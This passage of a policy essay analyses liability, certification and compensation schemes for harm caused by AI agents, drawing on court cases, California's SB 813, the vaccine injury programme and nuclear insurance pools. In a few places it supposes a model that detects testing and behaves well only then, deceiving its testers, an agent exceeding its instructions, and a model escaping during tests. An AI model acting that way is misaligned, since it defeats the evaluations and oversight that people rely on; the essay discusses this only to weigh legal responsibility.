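The protection in *Riegel* depends on a thorough review. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application of this kind. Many other devices reach the market through a shorter review, which took about 20 hours on average and mainly checks whether they resemble an older device. In 1996 the Court let patients sue over a device that went through this shorter review. Medtronic would also have lost its protection if it had departed from the design the FDA approved.

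In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient keep an award of about $6.7 million against a drug maker, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Diana Levine, a musician, lost a forearm after a clinic injected Wyeth's nausea drug by a risky method and it reached an artery. The label warned about this method but did not forbid it. The Court reasoned that Congress had not limited such lawsuits over drugs as it had over devices, and that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. It added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits help reveal unknown dangers.

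AI developers are now closer to Wyeth's position, because they can change a model whenever they like. To give them Medtronic's protection on the same reasoning, a legislature would need an agency that reviewed each model thoroughly and controlled later changes. Such control could delay repairs as well as risky updates. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical devices that contain AI by letting a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

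### Military contractors and anti-terrorism products

David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned in 1983 after a crash off the coast of Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards and the water held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court voted five to four to create a defence for military contractors. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any danger that only the contractor knew about.

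The Court reasoned that designing military equipment means weighing safety against combat performance, and that this choice belongs to the government. If victims could sue the contractor over that choice, the government would pay through higher prices. This reasoning could cover a model that the Pentagon ordered to its own specifications, but it does not cover a commercial agent that a developer designed for its own customers and an agency only approved. A developer that knew how its agent could fail and kept this from the agency would lose the defence in any case.

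Congress went further in the SAFETY Act of 2002. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies hesitated to sell anti-terrorism products because a single attack could bankrupt them. Under the act, a seller can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for two levels of protection. At the lower level, the seller must carry liability insurance and cannot owe more than the amount the department requires it to carry. The department may not demand so much insurance that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. At the higher level, which requires a fuller safety review, courts also presume that the seller has the contractor defence. Victims can overcome this presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application. Both levels apply only if the department declares the event an act of terrorism.

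If a cap is tied to insurance, the money to pay victims is likely to be available. But the cap then depends on how much cover insurers will sell, not on how much harm the product can do. If insurers would sell the developer in the example case only $500 million of cover, victims would receive 12.5 cents for each dollar of their losses.

The protection may also reach companies that never applied for it. In 2018 the hotel company MGM Resorts sued more than 1,000 people affected by the previous year's mass shooting in Las Vegas. MGM argued that they could not sue it because its security contractor had SAFETY Act certification. It settled for up to $800 million before a court ruled on that argument. Thousands of deployers may use one approved AI model, so a law on AI approvals should specify whether approval protects them too.

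### Scherer's certificate

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, published one of the first detailed plans for regulating AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Under his plan, a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but those responsible for them would be strictly liable, jointly and severally, for the harm the systems caused. Anyone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence.

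Scherer's certificate therefore relieves a careful developer of paying for harm that happens anyway, but it doesn't excuse carelessness. In the example, this relief is worth $16 million a year to a developer that can pay all damages, but only $4 million a year to one that can pay no more than $1 billion. The poorer developer would do better to skip both the certificate and the $20 million precaution, because without them it would expect to pay only $10 million a year in damages. A voluntary scheme is thus least attractive to the developers least able to pay their victims.

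### Ball's private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes leaving certification to private organisations. A government commission would license several of them, and each would publish its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of these organisations and would then have to pass its audit every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm from a customer's misuse of its model. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

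Certification would apply to the company as a whole. Ball points out that developers update their models almost weekly, so an approval of one version would soon be out of date.

The main argument for the protection is that AI is like electricity or the telephone, a technology with so many uses that its supplier cannot answer for all the misuses. People defrauded by a caller, for example, cannot sue the phone company. Ball adds that courts ask what harm a company could foresee, and that it is hard to say what a maker of human-level intelligence could not foresee. The comparison works fairly well for open-weight models, whose developers cannot watch how people use them. It is weaker for developers that run their own models, because they can refuse harmful requests and look for signs of misuse, while phone companies do not screen what callers say.

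Ball would keep developers liable when a model escapes during their own tests. The protection would also not cover the example case if the agent exceeded its instructions and no client misused it. But if the clients had switched off the approval step, the developer would call that misuse, and if that claim succeeded, it would avoid the $800 million it would otherwise owe. One of the weaker versions Ball suggests would end the protection above a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, or replace it there with a presumption of care. The federal framework that The Fulcrum summarised would also protect developers from misuse claims, but as a general principle rather than a reward for certification.

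### How California removed the shield

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) notes that Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifiers. The bill's March 2025 version went well beyond Ball's plan. If a private certifier had approved a model, nobody could recover damages for injury or property damage from its developer, deployer or user, except for intentional misconduct.

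The committee imagined a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and sends its cars out anyway. One car kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot sue the company or the developer. The committee also warned that deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers, because nobody could then show they had caused harm on purpose.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. By June 2026 the bill no longer included that presumption either. An Assembly committee then added a weaker rule, which is in the final law as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues over harm from an AI, the fact that an auditor examined the AI under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records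 that the Senate accepted the final text by 39 votes to 0, and the governor signed it on 9 September 2026.

The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", the auditors it recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The law does not require any developer to be audited. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors and bars unregistered ones from auditing AI, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

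Other states are trying variants. Connecticut is starting a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Weil (2026) writes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing, and Ohio has a bill. The federal FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

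### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, would require disclosure instead of approval. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) explains that developers would be immune from liability for AI errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers or engineers, used their systems. The professional would be responsible for the result. The developer would have to publish and maintain a description of the system's training data, limitations, known failures and safeguards, and would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or fraudulently.

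This makes sense when an AI gives advice that a trained person can check. A doctor can compare a suggested dose with a reference book before prescribing it. It makes less sense when an agent changes doses on its own, because the doctor may learn of the change only after the patient takes the drug. Haykel adds that the industry has no settled standard for such disclosures, so professionals may have to rely on incomplete or outdated information.

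| Proposal | What it would do in the example case | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scherer's plan | With a certificate, the families must prove negligence; without one, they need not | No legislature has adopted it |
| Ball's plan | Nothing, unless a client misused the agent | Fathom turned it into model legislation |
| SB 813, March 2025 | The families receive nothing if a certifier had approved the agent | Abandoned |
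| SB 813, as signed | The jury may consider an audit | Law; criteria due by 2028 |
| Connecticut's pilot | A certificate helps the developer but does not end the case | Law since spring 2026 |
| RISE Act | Protects the developer only where a licensed professional was using the agent | Not law; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it |

Lummis did not seek re-election in 2026, so another senator would have to reintroduce the RISE Act.

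### The case for protecting approved developers

A developer that knows what the law requires can plan for it. Ball argues that without such a scheme, judges and juries with no expertise in AI will set the first real safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrive. He recalls that liability became so unpredictable in the 1980s that makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to buy insurance. A single bad ruling could also set back American developers for months while foreign competitors continued.

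Liability protection also gives developers a reason to let outsiders test their systems. Haykel notes that a company with less to fear from lawsuits can be more open about how it works, which lets auditors find problems before anyone gets hurt. But a state can get testing without offering this protection. Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year.

The fairness argument depends on what the developer told the agency. Suppose the developer in the example case had described the precaution, and the agency had decided it was not worth $20 million a year. The agency would share the blame, and it would be harsh to call the developer careless for following its decision. But if the developer never mentioned the precaution, the agency approved the agent on incomplete information, as the FAA did with MCAS. Any protection should therefore cover only the risks the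 developer disclosed.

### What tests miss and what changes afterwards

An approval gives little information about rare events. The event in the example case has a 1% chance of happening in a year across all 500 clients, so a test that reproduced ten years of work at every client would have only about a 10% chance of triggering it. Real tests are much shorter, and the model may detect that it is being tested. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

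The official view of a model can change quickly. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 only three days after its release, even though its own officials had helped test it. If that testing had counted as an approval with full immunity, anyone the model harmed in those three days would have had no claim against Anthropic.

Updates make an approval even less informative. Haykel warns that an audit can become obsolete within weeks or months as models improve, perhaps before the certificate expires. A law can address the developer's own changes by ending the liability protection after any significant update that the agency has not reviewed. But that does not help when someone discovers a new way to attack an unchanged model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared that a developer with immunity would have little financial reason to look for such problems after certification.

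The consumer lawyers who opposed SB 813 made an especially good argument against immunity. A developer that meets a certifier's strict standard can already use this to persuade a court that it took care. Immunity changes the outcome mainly when the standard is too lax or the developer was careless in a way the standard did not cover, and victims most deserve to win in those cases.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an agency with power over releases will tend to serve the companies it regulates or punish the ones that politicians dislike. An agency may also run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would let developers release a model if the government's evaluators missed a deadline. Such a deadline is a reasonable safeguard against delay, but a model released this way should get no protection from lawsuits,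 because nobody has found it safe.

Haykel describes a narrower immunity that would apply only to claims by the companies and users that chose a certified agent, while strangers could still sue. In the example case, the developer would owe the families $90 million and could pay all of it, because the 500 clients would have no claim on its money. The clients would bear their own losses of $3.91 billion. But the developer would have far too little at stake to justify the precaution, so the clients would have to insist on it before buying.

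### Who chooses the certifier

Under most of these proposals, developers would choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. Weil objects that a certifier dependent on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and that developers can shop around for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose which agencies would rate their securities, and the agencies competed for the work by giving generous ratings. Weil thinks a liability shield makes the problem worse, because a developer then wants to do whatever earns the shield and has little reason to reduce risk in other ways.

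Supporters of private certification have several replies:

- The government can revoke a lax certifier's licence. Under Ball's plan, every developer it had certified would then lose protection at once, so careful developers would avoid certifiers that are known to be lenient.
- Certifiers need their reputations. The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after it had approved Enron's fraudulent accounts.
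- Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products, takes manufacturers' money and is still widely trusted.
- The alternative may be no outside check at all. A Fathom author writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal.

The threat of revoking a certifier's licence is a limited deterrent. If one certifier covered most of the large developers, a government might hesitate to strip them all of protection. Revocation also tends to come after the disaster. SB 813's original immunity depended on whether the model had a certificate when the harm occurred, so a later revocation would not have helped the victims. Weil adds that the government would need expertise to tell a lax certifier from a good one, and that its lack of expertise was the reason for using private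 certifiers.

Arthur Andersen is an awkward example because its reputation did not stop it from approving the accounts. Weil replies that fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in its early decades because they paid when buildings burned. Today, the buyers of the products it certifies are mostly the people a faulty product would hurt, so they care about its mark. Much of the harm from AI falls on strangers, whose preferences don't affect what developers buy. Weil would therefore give the certifiers' job to insurers.

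The new California law addresses only part of the objection. A verifier may charge the developer market rates but may not make its fee depend on the result. This rules out the most blatant form of bribery, but a verifier that gives its clients unfavorable results could still lose their business.

Even a respected evaluator may have to rely on a developer's money. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of AI processing, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. This does not show that METR was lenient, but another evaluator might worry about whether it would get more credits.

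The best remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Random assignment would work less well for AI at first, because a model's safety is much harder to measure than smoke and only a few organisations can audit frontier developers. But a legislature could adopt the common pool immediately. Anthropic's own policy proposal suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators.

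Certifiers could also be liable for their mistakes. In *Hanberg v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in shoes bearing the *Good Housekeeping* seal sue the magazine's publisher for endorsing them carelessly. Under the original SB 813, the harshest penalty a certifier faced was losing its designation. A small certifier could not cover a $4 billion loss, but even limited liability would give it some reason to refuse a bad model.

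### Should the state pay when its approval was wrong?

If the developer is immune and the certifier has little money, victims may turn to the government. The California Senate Judiciary Committee observed that under the original SB 813, the only party left to hold responsible for a wrong certification might be the Attorney General, who would have appointed the certifier. But California law protects the state from most claims over discretionary licensing decisions.

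Under federal law, the US government can be liable for breaking a fixed rule of its safety approval process, but not for judging badly within the rules. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), families of people who died in an aircraft fire sued over the FAA's approval of the plane. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because how thoroughly an agency checks a manufacturer's work is a policy choice that courts should not second-guess. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court let a case proceed from the family of a baby who caught polio from an approved vaccine, because they alleged that the agency had licensed the vaccine without test data that its own rules required.

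That line is sensible as long as victims can still sue the developer. If an agency approves an unsafe agent and the developer remains fully liable, the victims lose no legal claim, and making taxpayers pay as well would mainly benefit the developer. A regulator that had to pay for every error would also have a strong reason to approve nothing, since nobody could sue it for keeping a useful product off the market.

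The answer changes if approval removes or caps victims' claims. The state has then taken away a right from victims in order to encourage an industry, so it should make sure they are paid, with money from the approved developers rather than taxpayers. In the example case, a yearly fee covering the whole expected loss would be $40 million without the precaution and $16 million with it. The $24 million difference is more than the precaution costs, so the fee would restore the incentive that immunity had removed. But the agency would have to know whether the developer had really taken the precaution. If it charged everyone the same fee, careful developers would pay for careless ones.

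## Paying victims when the harm is treated as an accident

Under negligence law, victims receive nothing if everyone took proper care, whether or not a government had approved the agent. Under the last step of the five-step proposal, insurance would pay them. But someone first has to decide whether the harm was an accident, and a lot of money can depend on that decision.

### What counts as an accident

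Harm is an accident if no person or company intended it and no failure to take the required care is likely to have caused it. The AI's aims don't count, because the law does not treat the AI as a person.

A rare failure can be an accident even if the developer knew it could happen. Suppose the developer in the example case had paid for the precaution and the agent had gone wrong anyway, as it would about once in 250 years. Knowing about that risk would not by itself make the developer careless, just as airlines are not careless simply because they know that birds fly into engines. The failure would be an accident, provided that the developer had warned its clients and had no other precaution worth taking.

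The three deaths in the example don't count as an accident, because the developer skipped a $20 million precaution that would have saved $24 million a year. If the precaution had cost $30 million, skipping it would have been reasonable and the deaths would have counted as an accident, though the families would have suffered the same loss.

Harm from ambiguous instructions is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital manager tells an agent to "clear out the old prescriptions", and it cancels some that patients still need. A careful manager might have noticed the ambiguity. A careful developer would probably have made the agent list the prescriptions and ask before cancelling them, which takes almost no effort. If the agent did ask, and the manager approved a list that would have looked right to any sensible reader, the harm was an accident, but in most other versions of this case somebody was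 careless.

A model might also deceive its testers by behaving well whenever it detects a test. The developer then looks like the victim of a fraud, though no person committed one. Whether the harm counts as an accident depends on how far the developer relied on the tests. This danger is well known, so a careful developer would also limit what the agent can do and monitor it after release. If the developer did both, the harm may be an accident. A developer that saw signs of deception and kept quiet about them is in a much worse position, as Boeing was after withholding information about MCAS from regulators.

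Everyone involved has a stake in the classification:

| | If it was an accident | If the developer was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Owes nothing in negligence | Owes full damages, up to what it has |
| Clients | Bear their own losses unless a scheme covers them | Can claim against the developer |
| Families | Receive whatever a scheme pays | Can claim full damages, often years later |
| Compensation fund | Bears the cost | Can try to get its money back |
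| Agency that approved the agent | Can defend its approval | Has to explain what it missed |

Families don't always gain from proving fault. In the example case, a finding of carelessness bankrupts the developer, and each family receives only $7.5 million of the $30 million it is owed. A scheme that promptly paid $10 million for each accidental death would leave them better off.

Whenever an AI agent has caused a serious injury, a compensation scheme should pay first, as airlines do under the Montreal Convention, so that families don't face a long wait. The accident test should then decide only who finally bears the cost.

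### How the vaccine programme pays

Since 1988, the United States has run a no-fault scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries without considering whether the manufacturer was careless. Congress created it because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. To claim, a person must have received a covered vaccine and suffered a serious injury, usually one lasting more than six months.

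The victim still has to show that the vaccine caused the injury. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If an injury meets the table's requirements, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For other injuries, the victim needs evidence that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. Federal court officials called special masters decide disputed claims.

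The vaccine injury compensation programme covers medical costs and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The 1986 act also set the payment for a death at $250,000, with no adjustment for inflation. The money comes from an excise tax on vaccines (Reiss, 2026, *Vaccine injury compensation program*), set at 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. Victims must go through the programme before they can sue a manufacturer. They may then reject the result and go to court, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot argue that the vaccine's design was defective.

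By August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 claims and compensated 13,310 of them, about half, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs it. The programme has paid out about $5.6 billion. Of the claims filed from 2006 to 2024 and since decided, 74% succeeded. Those awards amount to about two for every million doses distributed, although HRSA's own summary gives the rate as one per million.

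The vaccine injury programme ignores fault, but there is still plenty to dispute, and decisions are slow, taking two to three years on average. About 60% of the compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme also pays claimants' lawyers, often even when the claimants lose. Lawyers' fees and costs rose from about 5% of its spending in 1995 to 31% in 2025.

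Proving cause would be the main difficulty for AI as well, and a table could help too. If the logs show that an agent changed a patient's prescription and the patient then took a harmful dose, the scheme could presume that the agent was the cause, without thousands of reruns. But agents change much faster than vaccines, so the table would need frequent updates. The developer would hold most of the logs, so the scheme should presume against a developer that cannot produce them.

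### The nuclear pool

Vaccines cause a steady trickle of injuries. Nuclear power has the opposite problem of a very rare accident that could ruin the company responsible. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor owners take on all liability to the public for nuclear damage. After a severe release of radiation they must waive most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current layers:

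| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The insurer of the site where the accident happened |
| Next $15.0 billion | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million per reactor |
| Next $0.75 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses |

The owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and they pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year. Collecting the full amount would therefore take more than six years, and some victims might wait that long to be paid.

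Insurers can make the first payments very quickly. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and later repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. Some recipients returned what they had not spent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that the last lawsuit ended in 2003 and that the total reached about $71 million.

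No accident has exhausted the first layer, so nobody has tested the pool. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about damage above that limit, and the act does not say where the money would come from.

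### Trout's argument from nuclear power

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for frontier AI developers. Developers would have strict, limited and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would also have to carry insurance. A legislature could define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure or the target, such as critical infrastructure.

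The developer's liability would be strict because developers can usually prevent such accidents most cheaply. As models become more autonomous, clients have less control over them and know less about them than the developer does. The developer could still use a victim's own wrongdoing as a defence.

Trout argues that capping liability need not make developers more careless, because a developer's wealth already limits what it pays. If the cap is well above that wealth and insurance is compulsory up to the cap, victims receive more money than they would under unlimited liability. For example, a fully insured cap of $3 billion would triple the $1 billion otherwise available. Trout also expects that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that raising it far beyond $200 billion would reduce the amount of AI without making it safer.

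Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer. Without it, an insurer that covered the developer, its cloud supplier and many of its clients might have to pay on hundreds of policies after one event, so it would set aside money for all of them and sell less cover to each customer. Having a single liable party also avoids a lot of litigation.

Insurance would be compulsory partly so that developers that underestimate the danger still pay for it now, through their premiums.

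The argument for a cap is convincing for the developer in the example, but much less so for a rich company. The nuclear scheme's cap of $16.3 billion equals about two months of Alphabet's 2024 profit. A cap would have to be far higher to help anyone harmed by Alphabet's models.

Exclusivity is harder to accept because an AI developer often has little control over its clients, whereas a reactor's owner usually controls how the reactor runs. If a hospital switched off the approval step and a patient died, the developer would pay the family and the hospital would owe them nothing, so the hospital would have less reason to be careful. Letting the developer's insurer recover part of the money from a seriously careless client would restore some of that incentive, but it would also lead to some of the litigation that Trout wants to avoid.

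The nuclear comparison has other limits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. Instruments can locate and measure a radiation leak. A nuclear loss can also be shared across 95 reactors, while only a few frontier developers could share an AI loss. After an AI catastrophe, governments might shut down several of those developers' models at once, just when the developers had to pay into the pool.

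### Other pools, universal cover and public money

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot afford the damages, all other frontier developers should have to pay. Riskier developers would pay a larger share. Friedman argues that companies would then monitor each other and share safety techniques, whereas today each fears falling behind if it slows down alone.

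Friedman suggests that the scheme measure risk with a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue from AI. Both mainly measure a developer's size, so a developer could not reduce its share by being careful. Rivals would also need access to each other's confidential work to monitor it properly, and competition law might prevent that.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, 2026) prefer a mutual insurer that the frontier companies would own and that would enforce standards and review incidents. Shipowners have long insured each other through mutual clubs. Stetler (*Reinsuring AI*, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federally backed reinsurance for the largest ones.

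*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, also recommends preparing a layered scheme but waiting to authorise it until there is enough loss data. It cites an industry sketch in which private insurance covers about $500 million and an industry pool covers a further amount in the low tens of billions. CSIS overstates the government's commitment when it says the government backs both layers of the nuclear scheme, because the act commits Congress only to consider further relief. The research was funded by Fathom, which promotes private certification of AI.

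A government layer needs a clear trigger. Without one, CSIS warns, litigation over the trigger could take up the first decade. It wants the law to define the type of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies the event. Even a clear procedure can leave room for discretion. For example, the Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism under the federal terrorism insurance programme.

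Universal injury insurance would avoid arguments about whether an AI was involved. The online essay *Who Goes to Jail When AI Kills?* (Sentinel Intelligence, 2026) suggests New Zealand's scheme as a model. Since 1974 the scheme has covered almost all accidental injuries, regardless of who was to blame, and it pays for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings. In return, victims give up the right to sue for compensation. This is attractive for small injuries, because few people would sue an AI developer over a broken leg. But the money comes from general levies and taxes, so a careless developer would hardly notice the cost unless the government added a levy on AI. The scheme also does not cover purely financial losses, which make up most of the harm in the example case.

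The current US government is unlikely to offer AI developers public money. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility".

### Subsidy, weaker care and underpayment

Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability limit a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay for the worst accidents. Its supporters answer that victims have a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. A government guarantee for AI would have value even in years when nobody claimed on it, although CSIS argues that such a backstop would cost nothing if it never triggered. For example, if there is a 1% yearly chance that the government will have to pay $1 billion, a free guarantee is worth $10 million a year to the industry. The government can remove this subsidy by charging for the guarantee, but it would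 have to estimate a risk that insurers find difficult to price.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions why the public should underwrite AI. Vaccination also protects people who were never vaccinated, which is a reason to spread its costs, but an agent that processes invoices for a bank has no such obvious benefit for strangers. Tran also points out that national schemes work poorly for harm that crosses borders. A legislature would have to decide whether a family abroad could claim from a fund in the developer's country.

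The second objection is that developers will take less care if others pay. The usual reply is to let whoever pays the victims recover the money from a negligent developer, a right called subrogation. Victims still get paid quickly, and negligent developers still bear the cost. However, an insurer normally cannot recover a loss from its own policyholder, because the policyholder bought cover for that loss. Subrogation is therefore useful mainly when an industry pool, a government or the victim's own insurer pays.

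Underpayment is a serious danger, as the separate US programme for vaccines and drugs used in emergencies shows. It handles claims over Covid-19 vaccines and other products whose makers are immune from nearly all lawsuits. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 eligible (under 2%) and paid only 90 people, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Many claims may have been weak, and some lacked medical records. But the programme also demands stronger evidence than the ordinary vaccine scheme, has a one-year deadline, does not cover lawyers' fees and gives claimants no independent judge.

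Politicians can also change who gets paid. Aboulenein reports in *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries* on a new initiative by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist whose department administers both programmes. An AI fund could likewise start paying too much or too little after an election. The best protection is to let victims sue for whatever the scheme leaves unpaid, though developers would then get less certainty in return for their contributions.

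### Three layers in the example case

Suppose a legislature adopts a scheme with these invented terms:

1. The developer's compulsory insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. Ten other developers pay the next $2.5 billion in equal instalments over five years.
3. The government pays the rest.

Each family receives $200,000 within a month of the logs showing that the agent was involved, and a total of $3 million within a year. Families don't have to prove fault, and they can still sue for the rest of their loss. Deaths and injuries have priority over business losses at every stage.

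| | Each family | Average client |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $30 million | $7.82 million |
| Developer's insurer, first month | $200,000 | nothing |
| Developer's insurer, rest of the first year | $2.8 million | $0.98 million |
| Other developers, years one to five | nothing | $5 million |
| Government, once claims pass $3 billion | nothing | $1.84 million |
| Developer, if a court finds it careless | $27 million | nothing |

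If the court decides that the harm was an accident, each family keeps its $3 million but gets no more. Without the scheme, each family would get nothing if the court found an accident, and only $7.5 million if it found carelessness.

The developer has $500 million left after its insurance has paid. If it was careless, the families take $81 million of that. The other developers and the government can claim the remaining $419 million, but they have paid out $3.42 billion, so they get back about 12% of what they paid.

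The risk of losing $500 million also gives the developer too little reason to be careful. The precaution costs $20 million but would save the developer only $5 million a year on average in such losses, and perhaps another $3 million in premiums. The scheme could close this gap by charging each developer in advance for the expected cost of the upper two layers. This developer would pay $34.2 million a year without the precaution and $13.7 million with it, a difference of $20.5 million. Collecting equal shares from other developers after the event, as the nuclear pool does, would not give it this incentive.

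Businesses bear almost 98% of the loss in the example, and they can buy their own insurance. If the scheme covered only deaths and injuries, the families' $90 million could be paid in full and still fit easily within the first layer. At $3 million per death, the other developers would have to contribute only after an event that killed more than 166 people, and the government only after one that killed more than 1,000. The clients would have to rely on their own insurance and on claims against the developer.

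## What insurance can cover and whether it makes developers careful

A scheme that pays victims first from the developer's own insurance works only if some insurer will sell that cover. Insurance could also prevent harm if careless developers had to pay more for it than careful ones. But even the largest developers struggle to buy as much cover as they might need, and researchers disagree about whether more cover would make AI safer.

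### How a liability policy works

Third-party liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to people it has harmed. First-party insurance, such as a client's cover for its own corrupted accounts, pays for the policyholder's own losses. In either kind of policy, the limit is the most the insurer will pay, the deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays first, and an exclusion is a kind of loss that the policy does not cover. Insurers buy reinsurance, under which another company pays part of their losses.

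Suppose the developer in the example case has a policy with a $50 million deductible and a limit of $300 million above that. If a single client wins $8 million from the developer, the insurer pays nothing. If the agent fails at all 500 clients and the developer owes $4 billion, the developer pays the first $50 million, the insurer pays the next $300 million, and the developer owes the remaining $3.65 billion. If the policy excludes harm from AI, the insurer pays nothing in either case.

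### A premium that follows the risk

Suppose an insurer covers the full $4 billion with no deductible, and the developer is strictly liable, so the insurer has to pay even if the developer was careful. If the premium equals the expected loss, it works like a yearly fee on approved developers. Taking the $20 million precaution lowers the premium from $40 million to $16 million, which leaves the developer $4 million a year better off.

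The incentive works because the insurer, unlike the developer, can lose the whole $4 billion. But the developer would not choose to buy this policy. Without insurance it can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected yearly costs, including the precaution, compare as follows:

| | No insurance | Full insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | $10 million | $40 million |
| With the precaution | $24 million | $36 million |

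The developer's cheapest option is to buy no insurance and skip the precaution. If the law requires full insurance, the developer pays $40 million without the precaution and $36 million with it, so taking the precaution is cheaper. This is the basic case for making insurance compulsory.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The insurer first has to know how likely a disaster is, and it can't learn this from the developer's record. A developer that takes the precaution has a 96% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and one that skips it has a 90% chance, so a clean ten-year record is very weak evidence that a developer takes the precaution. If the insurer can narrow the yearly risk only to between 0.1% and 3%, the right premium could be anything from $4 million to $120 million.

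AI also changes quickly, so past claims may not predict future ones well. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect harm from models that aren't good enough for a task to become rarer as models improve. But they warn that harm from models with the wrong goals may grow as those models become more capable. An insurer that relied on past claims might charge too much for the first risk and too little for the second.

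A fault that strikes every client at once is much more expensive to insure than separate faults with the same average cost. Suppose an insurer covers 500 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $8 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about five claims a year, and $100 million would cover them in all but about one year in 500. If a single fault with a 1% chance a year hits all 500 clients together, the average cost is still $40 million a year, but the insurer needs $4 billion to pay the claims. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting their money at risk, that adds $5 million to the clients' premiums in the first case and $200 million in the second.

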